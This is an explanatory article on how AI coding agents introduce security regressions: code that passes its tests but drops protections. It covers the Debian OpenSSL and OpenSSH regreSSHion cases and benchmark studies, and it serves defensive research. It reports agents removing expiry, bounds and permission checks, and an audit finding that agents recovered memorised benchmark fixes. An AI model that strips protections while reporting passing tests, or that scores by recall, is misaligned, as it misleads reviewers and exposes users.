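# Catching security regressions in code written by AI agents

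## What is a security regression, and why can tests miss it?

A security regression is a change to a program that breaks a security property that used to hold. A security property is a statement about what the program must never allow, such as a stranger reading a private file. The changed program may work as well as before for its ordinary users, yet somebody can now do something the previous version prevented. Programmers have introduced such regressions for decades while fixing, extending and tidying software. Coding agents now write a large share of software changes, and they too can remove a protection while the code still works and every test passes.

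### The path of a change

Work on an existing program usually starts with a request to fix a bug, add a feature or clean up a function. A coding agent is a language model that can carry out such a request on its own. It reads the codebase to find the relevant files, edits them, runs the project's tests and edits again if any fail, often for many rounds. It then opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that others can inspect before the changes enter the project. The pull request shows the old lines against the new ones in a view called a diff.

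Two checks normally follow. A server runs the project's automated tests, called its test suite, on the changed code. Each test is a short program that calls a piece of the software with a chosen input and compares the result with the answer its author expected. A reviewer, either a person or another AI model, then reads the diff and approves it or asks for changes. After approval, someone merges the change into the shared codebase, and the next release carries it to users. Some teams put much more effort into review than others. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes "vibe coding" as a practice in which people state their goals in plain language and review the resulting code very little.

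The agent uses the test suite to decide when its work is finished, and the reviewer uses it as evidence that the change is sound. A gap in the suite therefore makes both judgments less reliable.

### Regressions, new flaws and ordinary bugs

Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, give the idea of a regression a form that a computer can count. They studied language models that repaired descriptions of cloud infrastructure over several rounds, with a scanner running a list of security checks after each round. For a check c, a regression occurs between round i and round i + 1 when

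c ∈ PASSED(i) and c ∈ FAILED(i + 1).

The formula compares two versions, so it does not count a check that has always failed. It also misses the loss of any property that nobody has written a check for. Even a written check can give an ambiguous result. Suppose a configuration has two encrypted storage areas, and the next version encrypts only one of them. The encryption check now passes for one area and fails for the other. Agyekum and Santos count this case under their standard rule but exclude it under their strict rule, even though one area has lost its encryption.

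Some security specialists use "regression" more narrowly. In *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024), the security company Qualys uses it to mean a flaw that developers fixed and a later release reintroduced. The wider definition also covers the loss of a protection that had never failed before.

A flaw in new code is not necessarily a regression. If an agent adds a messaging feature that lets any user read anyone's messages, the flaw is serious, but it isn't a regression because the program had no messages to protect before. New code does cause a regression if it exposes something that was already protected. For example, an agent might add an export button that lets users download private documents without checking who is requesting them. The distinction matters for detection because a regression has an earlier version that behaved correctly,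 and a checker can compare the two versions.

When an ordinary bug stops a page from loading or makes a total come out wrong, whoever needed it usually complains. A security regression typically lets someone see or do something they shouldn't, while everything still works for legitimate users. The person who gains this access has little reason to report it and may not even know they have it.

### A shared document

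Consider a service that stores documents. The owner of a document may always read it, and may share it with another user until a set time, when the share expires. Let allow(u, d, t) mean that the program lets user u read document d at time t. The rule is then:

allow(u, d, t) if and only if u owns d, or d has a share for u with t < expiry.

A programmer might write it like this in the language Python:

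```python
def allow(user, doc, now):
    if doc.owner == user:
        return True
    share = doc.shares.get(user)
    return share is not None and now < share.expiry
```

The project has three tests for this function. One confirms that the owner gets in, another that a user with a current share gets in, and the last that a stranger does not. Someone asks an agent to simplify the function, and the agent proposes:

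```python
def allow(user, doc, now):
    return doc.owner == user or user in doc.shares
```

The new version is shorter and easier to read, and all three tests pass. But it drops the expiry check, so every share now lasts as long as its record stays in the system. A contractor whose access was meant to end in March can still open the document in June and read whatever the owner has added since. The only clue in the function itself is that it no longer uses the argument `now`.

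| Who asks | Correct answer | Answer after the change | Does a test cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Admit | Admit | Yes |
| A user whose share is current | Admit | Admit | Yes |
| A user whose share has expired | Refuse | **Admit** | No |
| A stranger with no share | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |

The rule's "if and only if" combines two claims. The "if" part means that owners and users with current shares can read the document, which is what people want from the service. The "only if" part means that nobody else can read it, which is the security property. The agent's edit broke only the second part.

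A functional test checks that a program does what its users want, while a security test checks that it blocks what an attacker wants. The first two tests in the example are functional. The third, with the stranger, is a security test, but it covers only one kind of reader who should be refused, and the project had no test for the other. A tool that measures line coverage would not have revealed this gap, because the three tests together run every line of the original function and the tool would report 100 percent.

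A security property must hold for every input, but a test checks only one. A service with 1,000 users and 10,000 documents has ten million pairs of user and document, and whether the user should have access to the document can change over time for each pair. Three tests check only three of those pairs. Functional tests are also only samples, but users find many of the failures they miss, because thousands of people use the intended features every day and complain when they fail. Few people try forbidden actions except by accident or with malicious intent.

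A fourth test, with an expired share, would catch this particular change. The case is easy to think of here because the whole rule is written in one line, and the test then takes a minute to write. But in most projects the rules are spread across many functions, with exceptions that the original programmers may never have recorded.

Real projects often lack the fourth test, as Zhao and colleagues' selection of test tasks for coding agents shows. They started from more than 20,000 changes in which human developers had repaired a known vulnerability, and discarded those in which the developers had not also changed the tests. They then ran the tests on the code from before and after each repair, and kept a case only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired version passed both. This left 186 tasks, covering 79 types of weakness in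 the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. On average, a task has 66.9 functional tests and 3.5 security tests.

That ratio somewhat overstates the neglect. Zhao and colleagues took their security tests from the repairs and counted any older test of a refusal, like the one with the stranger, as functional. They also selected cases in which the existing tests had missed the flaw, so their collection can't show how often test suites catch such flaws. The timing of the tests is more informative than the ratio. In these projects, developers added the decisive test along with the repair, when they already knew what to look for.

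Several groups have measured how often agents write code that works but is insecure. But tests were weak evidence of security long before agents, and careful people working on security software have run into this problem. Agyekum and Santos cite work by Braz and colleagues on 78 regression vulnerabilities at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, which found that bug fixes had introduced the flaws. Two other cases are unusually well documented.

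### Debian's OpenSSL package, 2006 to 2008

OpenSSL is a widely used cryptography library. The maintainers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, package such software for their users and sometimes modify it. In 2006, one of their changes made OpenSSL's random numbers predictable. The flaw is listed as CVE-2008-0166 in the public register of known vulnerabilities.

A cryptographic key protects nothing if an attacker can guess the random numbers used to make it. OpenSSL therefore collects unpredictable data in a pool and derives its random numbers from it. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors in running programs, kept warning that OpenSSL was using memory that had never been assigned a value. OpenSSL's developers did this on purpose, hoping to add a little randomness, but the warnings also appeared in any program that used the library. Debian's maintainer traced the warnings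 to two identical lines in different functions and, in May 2006, asked on an OpenSSL mailing list whether removing both would do harm. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) reports that a reply from an openssl.org address favoured removal if it helped with debugging, and that a second reply was also encouraging.

Edge (2008) explained in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* that one of the two removals was harmless and the other crippled the generator. The harmful one removed the line that mixed incoming data into the pool. Without that line, according to *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009), the function mixed in the length of the data but not the data itself. The main thing that still varied was the process ID, a number that the operating system gives to each running program and that stayed below 32,768 at the time. For a key of a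 given type and size, on a given kind of machine, that left at most 32,768 possible seeds, the starting values from which a generator computes its output. The Debian Wiki gives 32,767, since process ID zero belongs to the core of the operating system. Allowing for three kinds of machine and three variants in how the software started, Yilek and colleagues could generate all 294,912 possible weak keys for each key size.

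OpenSSL had a safeguard against this danger. It kept a running estimate of the randomness it had collected and returned an error if the estimate was too low. The Debian change stopped the data from reaching the pool, but the estimate still rose, so OpenSSL did not return the error.

Tests would also have struggled to catch the flaw. In the discussion below the essay, Cox observed that the output of any single run still looked perfectly random, and he could not think of a plausible test that would have exposed the problem. The flaw let separate runs produce the same keys, which a test of one run cannot detect. A reader suggested in 2011 that a test could generate 100,000 keys and examine them statistically. If each key came from a fresh process, this would have worked, because so few keys were possible that some would have repeated, but someone would have had to suspect repetition before writing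 such a test.

The change received little human review. The question on the mailing list quoted the two lines without naming the functions around them, and Cox suspects that whoever answered never looked at the code. He thinks an OpenSSL developer who read a proper diff would probably have found the mistake. Edge makes a similar point about the finished change, which Debian never submitted to the OpenSSL project.

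The first faulty version entered Debian on 17 September 2006, and Debian announced the flaw almost twenty months later, on 13 May 2008. The official advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), credits Luciano Bello with the discovery. A chat log that a reader posted under Cox's essay suggests that Bello found the flaw by accident, when he needed a large number of primes and kept getting duplicates.

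Finnie had come close to finding the bug a year earlier. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (Finnie, 2024) describes how Finnie was running virtual servers for a marketing company some months after Debian's April 2007 release, and noticed that more than half of the servers on that release had the same login key. Finnie tried to reproduce the fault but failed, because each extra command typed while investigating shifted the process ID and so changed the key. Finnie then replaced the duplicate keys and stopped investigating.

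Keys generated by the faulty code remained weak after the code was fixed. Yilek and colleagues scanned over 50,000 web servers daily after the announcement and found 751 with weak keys. Of the servers that were vulnerable at the start of the scans, 30 percent were still vulnerable almost six months later. *The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys* (Böck, 2024) reports that in early 2024, hundreds of systems for signing email still used keys from the faulty generator.

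### OpenSSH, 2006 to 2024

OpenSSH, a set of programs for logging in to remote computers securely, includes a server that gives each visitor a limited time to log in. When the time runs out, an alarm interrupts the server and runs a short piece of code to end the connection. In 2006 the researcher Mark Dowd reported that this code called functions that are unsafe to run during an interruption, so an attacker might crash the server or take control of it (CVE-2006-5051). The developers fixed the flaw by adding a condition that made the server simply exit at that point. Qualys's advisory *regreSSHion* (2024) traces the flaw's return, as CVE-2024-6387, to an October 2020 revision of the logging code that removed the condition by accident.

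OpenSSH's developers write the software first for the operating system OpenBSD, then merge each change into a portable edition for Linux and other systems. The lost condition existed only in the portable edition. Damien Miller, the OpenSSH developer who made the mistake, writes in *Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem* (2025) that two lines went missing from a diff of about 500 during a manual merge. Other developers review essentially all significant changes to OpenSSH before they enter the code, but nobody reviews them again when they are merged into the portable edition, so the review took place before the error existed.

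DShield's *SSH "regreSSHion" Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH* attributes the return of old vulnerabilities to developers who add no test to keep them fixed. Such tests are generally worth adding, but an ordinary one would have done little to catch this flaw. The flaw takes effect only if the login-timeout alarm interrupts the server at exactly the wrong moment, and Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average to hit that moment. A test that let one login time out would almost always have passed.

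The regression stayed in the code for about three years and eight months. The release notes, OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024), list versions 8.5p1 to 9.7p1 as vulnerable, and Qualys counted over 14 million potentially vulnerable servers reachable from the internet. Its researchers had found the flaw in the current server and realised only after further investigation that it was the one from 2006. They contacted the developers on 19 May 2024, at once after finding that someone had already run into the regression and reported it in OpenSSH's public bug tracker as an ordinary bug, a server that froze in the same alarm code. The developers fixed the code on 6 June and released the repaired version on 1 July.

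## How often is agents' working code insecure?

The Debian and OpenSSH regressions are single cases, so we can't calculate a rate from them. Measuring how often coding agents write working but insecure code requires many tasks, each with a known security risk and a test for it. Zhao and colleagues' SusVibes benchmark takes the risks and the tests from vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed.

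### How SusVibes builds a task

One of the 186 tasks comes from Django, a widely used Python web framework. Its developers once repaired a flaw in `verify_password()`, which checks a password typed at login against the stored record. Zhao and colleagues took the version just before the repair, in which the function worked but still had the flaw, and had an AI agent delete the function. They told a second agent to write a request for the missing feature, describing what it should do without mentioning security. A third agent compared the request with the repaired code, line by line. If the repair contained anything the request did not imply, the process started again with a larger deletion.

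The coding agent being tested receives the request and the project with the feature missing. It does not get the project's version history, where it could look up the answer. It has up to 200 steps to read files, write the feature and run code. Its solution must pass the functional tests and the hidden security tests.

In the Django task, the vulnerability is a difference in response time. Checking a password is deliberately slow, and the secure version runs the same slow computation for accounts with no usable password before refusing the login. Claude Sonnet 4, running in an agent program called SWE-agent, wrote a version that refuses these accounts immediately. Both versions give the right answer, so the functional tests pass. But a login attempt with a username that doesn't exist takes the full time, so a quick refusal reveals that the account exists. An attacker can use this to collect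 valid usernames and target their owners.

Another failure resembles the shared document whose access never expired. SWE-agent, this time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, rebuilt the part of a Python library that keeps users logged in. Its code read a session's start time and the maximum session age but never checked whether the session was too old, so a login cookie copied months earlier would still have worked.

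The tasks measure how often an agent leaves out a protection that the request did not explicitly ask for. The resulting flaws are not strictly regressions, because the agent is writing a feature that the project lacks at that point.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

Zhao and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and agent program. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most working code. It passed the functional tests on 57 percent of the tasks (106 solutions) and both the functional and security tests on 11.8 percent (22 solutions), so about four in five of its working solutions failed the security tests. Gemini 3 Pro in the same program passed both sets of tests on slightly more tasks, 12.9 percent, but produced far fewer working solutions. Changes that spread over several files were the hardest. On the 33 tasks that called for edits to more than two files, Claude Sonnet 4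 produced 10 working solutions (30.3 percent), of which one was secure (3 percent of the tasks).

Those models are now old, but Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* tests newer agents on a version of the same tasks. Endor Labs benefits commercially from low scores because it sells security tools for AI-written code, and it advertises one on the same page. Its published scores have still risen steeply within a year.

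*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, September 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Fable 5.1, running in the company's coding agent Claude Code, scored 87.2 percent for working code and 37.4 percent for secure code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in its agent Codex, came close behind in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026). That post lists Fable 5.1's secure score as 36.9 percent, a difference of one task. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* later reported that Fable 5.2 matched Fable 5.1 on security at 72 percent lower cost, and cut the median task time from 7.2 minutes to 1.9.

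| Model and agent program | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| Fable 5.2, Claude Code | 64.8% | 36.9% | 56.9% |

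The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to merge a change that has passed its tests. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, counted 67 secure solutions among Fable 5.1's 156 working ones, and compared merging on passing tests alone to flipping a coin. Finding the 67 secure solutions requires checking all 156, which would cost $7,800 if each check takes half an hour at $100 an hour, as Haynes assumes. Generating the code cost $672.

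Small differences in the table mean little, because each agent tried only 179 tasks, once each. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, a score near 37 percent has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the six-task difference between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra doesn't establish which is safer. The rise from about 8 percent to about 37 percent is much too large to be due to chance. Scores also depend on the program that runs the model. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported that the earlier Fable 5 scored 19.6 percent in Claude Code but 29 percent in the code editor Cursor.

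### Recalled fixes and over-strict tests

Every SusVibes task has a published solution that a model may have seen in training, which pushes scores up. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, June 2026) reports an audit of the leaderboard that confirmed 182 cases in which an agent had recovered the existing fix instead of working one out. In 137 of them, the fix came from training data. The clearest signs were long comments that matched the original word for word and vulnerability numbers that appeared in the agent's code but not in its instructions. Together, the audit and scoring corrections cut the secure score of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from 23.5 to 14.5 percent.

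The leaderboard now counts recalled solutions as failures, which can change the models' ranking. Opus 5 has a higher secure score than Fable 5.1 when recalled solutions are included (46.4 percent against 41.3), but a lower one when they count as failures (32.4 against 37.4). Neither method is quite right for predicting how a model will do on new code. Including recalled solutions credits the model with answers it won't have next time, while failing them treats those tasks as ones it couldn't have solved unaided. The change especially affects Fable 5.2, which had 63 solutions removed, so its 56.9 percent in the last column isn't evidence that its working code has become safer.

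Over-strict security tests lower scores because they may require details of one particular repair and reject a different solution that is just as safe. Zhao and colleagues had five software engineers inspect the security tests of 200 candidate tasks. The engineers judged 6.5 percent of the tests to be tied to the original developers' code, and another 44 percent to be sound but liable to reject some unusual secure solutions. They rewrote the tests where they could, which left 186 tasks in the final version. The headline result changed little. For SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* quotes the earlier, 200-task result, in which 61 percent of solutions worked and 10.5 percent were secure, compared with 57 percent and 11.8 percent in the final version.

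Endor Labs still runs all 200 tasks but leaves the over-strict ones out of its percentages. If it counted them as failures, Fable 5.1's secure score would be 33.5 percent instead of 37.4.

Neither correction addresses the opposite error, which is counting insecure code as secure. The hidden tests check for one historical flaw, so a solution that avoids it but introduces a different vulnerability still passes.

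### The same question in C and C++

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to catch new flaws as well as old ones. SusVibes starts from the version just before a repair, when the flaw may have been in the project for years. Chen and colleagues instead wanted to start from the point where a human introduced the flaw, so that the agent would face the same request and code as that person.

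Projects seldom record when a vulnerability was introduced, so the researchers took 4,993 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ software and searched the version histories for changes that might have caused them. For each candidate change, they ran a program that triggers the flaw and kept the case only if it worked on the version after the change but not on the one before. The same comparison defines a regression, although some of these changes may have added a flawed new feature without breaking an old protection. This test left 254 cases, which further checks reduced to 105 tasks from 41 projects. All involve memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

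An agent's solution counts as working only if it behaves like the human's version on every test in the project's suite. It counts as secure if the attack program fails and a static scanner, which looks for known weakness patterns without running the code, finds nothing new. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working solutions for 46.7 percent of the tasks and solutions that were both working and secure for 23.8 percent. The average secure score across all combinations of three agent programs and five models was 11.6 percent.

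The scanner makes these scores somewhat too harsh. The researchers examined 120 of the flagged solutions by hand and found about half to be harmless. But the scanner determined the outcome for only 4.9 percent of all solutions, so removing its false alarms would not change the scores much.

Agents repeated the human mistakes in only some of their attempts. Nearly half the tasks involve an overflow in a region of memory called the heap, and agents reproduced the original flaw in about 10 percent of their attempts at these. They did so in 33 percent of attempts at tasks where the flaw was copying data without checking its size. These results come from 2025 models and can't be compared directly with the SusVibes scores, because the programming language, the type of flaw and the definition of working code all differ.

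### Tasks that humans got wrong

Both benchmarks consist entirely of cases in which a human developer wrote the flaw first. Because of how SusVibes selects its tasks, the original human code would score 100 percent for working and zero for secure. Fable 5.1's secure score of 37.4 percent therefore doesn't show that it is more careful than a typical developer. The benchmark leaves out features that people wrote securely at the first attempt, and agents might do worse than people on some of those.

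The scores also don't show what share of all agent-written code is insecure, because the selected tasks concentrate on places where a protection is easy to forget. Ong and Vikati (2026) tested a more ordinary job. They asked Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 to build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and administrator controls, and left the security choices to the agents. They ran 33 attacks against the resulting applications. Those built on the FastAPI framework withstood 92 to 96 percent of the attacks, and those built on Next.js withstood 73 to 75 percent. About half of that gap came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically.

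On the SusVibes tasks, the same two pairs of agent and model have secure scores of 10.6 and 21.8 percent in the Endor Labs table. These scores count whole tasks, while Ong and Vikati count attacks repelled. Still, the contrast suggests that agents handle the standard protections of a new application much better than the unstated rules of an existing one. Ong and Vikati tested only one application in two frameworks, so their figures, like the benchmark scores, are not a general rate.

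### Prompts, hints and memory files

The SusVibes scores already reflect the obvious remedy of asking the agent for secure code. Zhao and colleagues told every agent to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, and Endor Labs gives a similar instruction.

Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger versions with SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4. In one, the agent had to pick the relevant weaknesses from a list before writing code. In the other, they told it which type of weakness the task involved.

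| Instruction | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Agent is told the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

When the agent first picked which types of weakness might apply to a task, the number of secure solutions rose by five, but the number of working ones fell by thirteen. It picked about seven types per task, though usually only one was correct, and it still often missed that one. When the agent was told the correct type, the number of secure solutions rose by six and the number of working ones fell by three. No ordinary user could give it that information, and even with it, nearly three quarters of the working code still had the flaw. Zhao and colleagues suggest that attention to security leads the agent to neglect some functional requirements.

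Ilya Kabanov found a similar pattern in newer models in a July 2026 study that used SusVibes and a benchmark of short code samples. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study but says it had no influence on the design or conclusions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a simple security prompt added 1 to 8 percentage points on the repository tasks. Instructions to think harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Two extra steps did help. When the models first had to write a threat model, a list of what an attacker might try, 43 to 49 percent of their solutions were both working and secure. A separate security review afterwards raised this to 47 to 56 percent, with computing costs four to five times those of writing the code alone. In several cases, a model named the right defence in its plan but left it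 out of the code.

Security prompts look more effective when an agent builds something from scratch. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 small web applications twice, once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without. The requirements cut scanner warnings per application by about a third. No more applications failed to start, but they relied on roughly twice as many outside software packages. Serious warnings about the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, while serious warnings about those packages rose from 198 to 344. Andročec counted scanner warnings, not confirmed flaws, and most of the improvement was in warnings about settings, such as missing security headers. In an existing project, somebody has usually chosen those settings already, which may explain why security prompts help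 less there.

The wording of the advice also matters. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents short Python tasks and counted how often their code worked but failed a security test. The rate was 27.5 percent of attempts without advice, 25.3 percent with a one-line reminder, and 24.2 percent with the full list of 218 secure coding principles from OWASP, a non-profit group for web security. Neither reduction was distinguishable from chance. Restating the relevant principle for the kind of code being written lowered the rate to 16.7 percent with little loss of working code, but somebody has to know which principle is relevant before the agent starts.

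Agents could in theory collect such advice themselves in project memory files, which they load at the start of every session. Guo and colleagues showed agents their failing security tests, and the agents repaired 85.7 percent of the flaws. In a new session, they made the same type of mistake in 26.7 percent of attempts, about as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure. None had saved the lesson without being asked. When the researchers asked the agents to write a note, it cut the rate of such mistakes on near-identical tasks from 36.7 to 13.9 percent but had no clear effect on other tasks with the same weakness. Many of the notes described the specific function the agent had just repaired.

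Bad advice in a memory file has not shown a clear effect either. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) compared agents with and without files that discouraged defensive checks. With the files, the share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. With only 36 tasks, each run once, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. When attempts at the same task with and without the bad file were paired, about one in seven pairs had only one secure solution, and that solution came from the attempt with the bad file as often as from the one without.

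The best result for written guidance comes from Guo and colleagues' system, which revises security principles based on an agent's own failures. It kept a revision only if new test runs showed that the agent's code became safer without breaking more often. On tasks unlike those used for the revisions, 97.1 to 98.5 percent of the agents' working code was secure with the guidance, compared with 79.7 to 81.9 percent without it. These tasks are far smaller than those in SusVibes, averaging about 8 edited lines compared with 175. Revising the principles also requires security tests, which many projects lack.

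## How do agents weaken protections that already exist?

In most of the benchmark tasks, an agent writes missing code, so there is no working protection for it to break. But when an agent fixes a bug, repairs a configuration or tidies a function, the code it changes may already contain a protection. People also break protections during such work, and Mozilla's bug tracker records many cases in detail.

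### The human baseline

When a change to Firefox breaks something, Mozilla's developers link the report of the fault to the report of the change that caused it. *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) found 187 security flaws with such a link in the public reports. Bug fixes caused 78 of them, enhancements such as new features caused 77, and engineering tasks such as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) caused 28. The other four had no label. The researchers then studied only the 78 caused by bug fixes. Their study shows how bug fixes break security, but not that bug fixes are the main cause, since enhancements caused almost as many flaws.

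The 78 flaws came from 72 fixes. Nearly half of these fixes changed how the code was organised, for example by moving a function to another module or removing duplicate code. The discussions had a median of 17 comments from 10 people, yet commenters worried about the security effects of the fix in only five of the 72 reports. In interviews, Mozilla developers said they relied on tools to catch such problems. Tools that check a running program for memory errors found 24 of the flaws, but users reported 30. One flaw had been in the code for seven years.

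The interviews also suggest one reason security tests are scarce. One maintainer said that adding a test for a vulnerability draws attackers' attention to the change, so the developers can't simply add one with the fix.

*How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, 2025) compared fixes by models and developers for the same issues, using more than 20,000 real issues from the benchmark SWE-bench. The open model Llama 3.3, working without an agent program, introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, while the original developers introduced 12. On the smaller test portion of the benchmark, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and the developers two. Those last counts are too small for a reliable comparison, but they give no sign of the elevenfold gap seen with Llama 3.3. All the counts include every new vulnerability, whether or not it involved removing an existing protection.

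Models can add a flaw even when the task is to remove one. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent programs on security tasks, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. They confirmed 170 results that passed the functional checks but were insecure. In about half of these, the agent left out a required protection, and in 30.6 percent it introduced a new vulnerability.

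### Five rounds of repair on cloud configurations

Agyekum and Santos measured regressions more directly by tracking individual protections from one version to the next. Many companies describe their cloud systems in text files that list each server, storage area and access rule. The researchers had language models write such files for a tool called Terraform in response to 458 requests. The scanner Checkov tested each file against security rules, and the model rewrote the file based on the errors, for up to five rounds. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, both available when data collection began in December 2024. They followed this fixed loop rather than choosing their own steps as agents do.

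The researchers ran the requests under 15 combinations of prompt and settings. Each run produced a timeline, the sequence of versions from the first draft to the last repair. Of the 5,968 timelines, 823 (13.8 percent) contained at least one regression under the standard rule, and 194 (3.3 percent) did under the strict one.

The two rates differ because one check can apply to several parts of a file. For example, a file may define two encrypted storage buckets, one of which loses its encryption in round i + 1. The encryption check c is only in PASSED(i) in the first round, but in both PASSED(i + 1) and FAILED(i + 1) in the next, so the inclusive rule counts a regression. The strict rule doesn't, because it also requires that c is in neither FAILED(i) nor PASSED(i + 1), and the bucket that is still encrypted keeps c in PASSED(i + 1).

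| Round i | Round i + 1 | Inclusive rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buckets encrypted | Neither encrypted | Regression | Regression |
| Both buckets encrypted | One encrypted | Regression | None |
| One bucket encrypted | The same one encrypted | Regression | None |

Under the strict rule, nine of ten buckets could lose their encryption without counting as a regression. The inclusive rule reports a regression in the last row, where nothing has changed. Agyekum and Santos describe most of the inclusive cases as artefacts of files with several resources. They defend 3.3 percent as the conservative estimate, correct only to an order of magnitude because they ran each combination once. They advise people who operate such systems to investigate the inclusive cases too.

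The rate per timeline also understates the risk of each repair, because some timelines ended after few or no rounds. Of the 4,440 steps from one scanned version to the next, 24.8 percent contained an inclusive regression and 5.2 percent contained a strict one.

The choice of rule can reverse a conclusion. When the models received relevant security documentation with each request, Mistral regressed in 33 to 41 percent of timelines and Gemini in 2 to 5 percent under the inclusive rule, but neither regressed under the strict rule. Mistral tended to rewrite larger parts of the file, which the researchers think produced more files with several resources of the same kind.

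In 79.0 percent of the steps with an inclusive regression, the model had restructured the file by adding, removing or renaming whole blocks while fixing an error, and the new blocks lacked a setting that the old ones had. Small edits accounted for 15.5 percent, deleted security settings for 3.6 percent, and 1.9 percent remained unclassified. A program assigned these causes by comparing the two versions of the file, and nobody checked the results by hand. The program tested for restructuring first, so a step that both reorganised the file and deleted a security setting counted only as restructuring. The size of the edits still supports the link to restructuring, since steps with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others.

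Of the 2,639 individual regressions under the inclusive rule, 36.6 percent were reversed later in the same timeline, usually in the next round. Other checks passed, failed and passed again as the model switched between solutions. The feedback listed current failures but not which checks had passed before, so the model had no direct warning that it had just broken something. A person watching only the overall score would have had no warning either, because the average share of checks passed rose from 73.2 percent before any repair to 83.1 percent after the third round.

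### Repeated rewriting of ordinary code

Two experiments on ordinary programs found that protections also disappear when a model repeatedly revises initially secure code. The earlier one, *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025), started with ten short C and Java programs that had passed several scanners and an expert review. GPT-4o rewrote each program ten times in a row under four kinds of request, with no human review in between, and the researchers looked for flaws after every round.

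The headline result is a 37.6 percent rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The starting programs had no known flaws, so this percentage must compare later versions with each other. The plain counts are easier to interpret. Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
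| Make it more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" it, with no detail | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

The requests for efficiency produced clearer regressions than the requests for new features, which introduced some of their flaws in new code. In the first round of edits to a program that managed memory, GPT-4o removed the bounds checks, which confirm that data fits in the space reserved for it. When asked only to improve a database program, the model had simplified the queries by the second round and dropped the mechanism that kept users' input from running as commands. Both edits resemble the simplified sharing function that lost its expiry check.

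Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar experiment with 24 small Python and Java programs. After ten rounds of requests to GPT-4o (August 2024 version), 43.7 percent of the sequences had more scanner warnings than at the start. Even when every request was to strengthen security, 28.6 percent of sequences ended up worse. For later models, the paper gives rates that count only serious warnings: 10.5 percent of sequences got worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 percent with DeepSeek-V3. The GPT-4o rate also included minor warnings, so it isn't directly comparable with these lower rates.

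Scanning the code after each round and rejecting any change that adds a warning can still miss weakened protections. Chen, Bian and colleagues tested this rule with GPT-5-Nano. As intended, no sequence of rounds ended with more serious warnings than it began with. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 review the first and last versions for weakened protections that the scanner had no pattern for. It judged 20.8 percent of the sequences to be worse at the end, compared with 12.5 percent without the rule.

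The researchers suggest that a clean scan led the model to make larger rewrites. Their data offer little support for this, because the total amount of changed code was almost the same with and without the scanner. The increase itself may also be due to chance, since the two rates correspond to 20 and 12 sequences if each method ran on 96, as in the rest of the study. A safer conclusion is that rejecting changes with new warnings did not prevent the hidden losses.

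Two examples show why a scanner can miss a lost protection. In one, a model was asked to simplify database code and deleted the function that validated users' input. The remaining code still built its queries safely, so it matched no known vulnerability pattern, but it had lost one of its two layers of defence. In the other, the model was asked for an administrator shortcut and added a route that skipped the permission check.

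A more successful system in the same study first listed the protections in the code, such as validation functions and permission checks, and then rejected edits that removed them. This reduced hidden degradation to 2.1 percent of sequences, but it also meant that the model completed only 77 percent of the requested changes.

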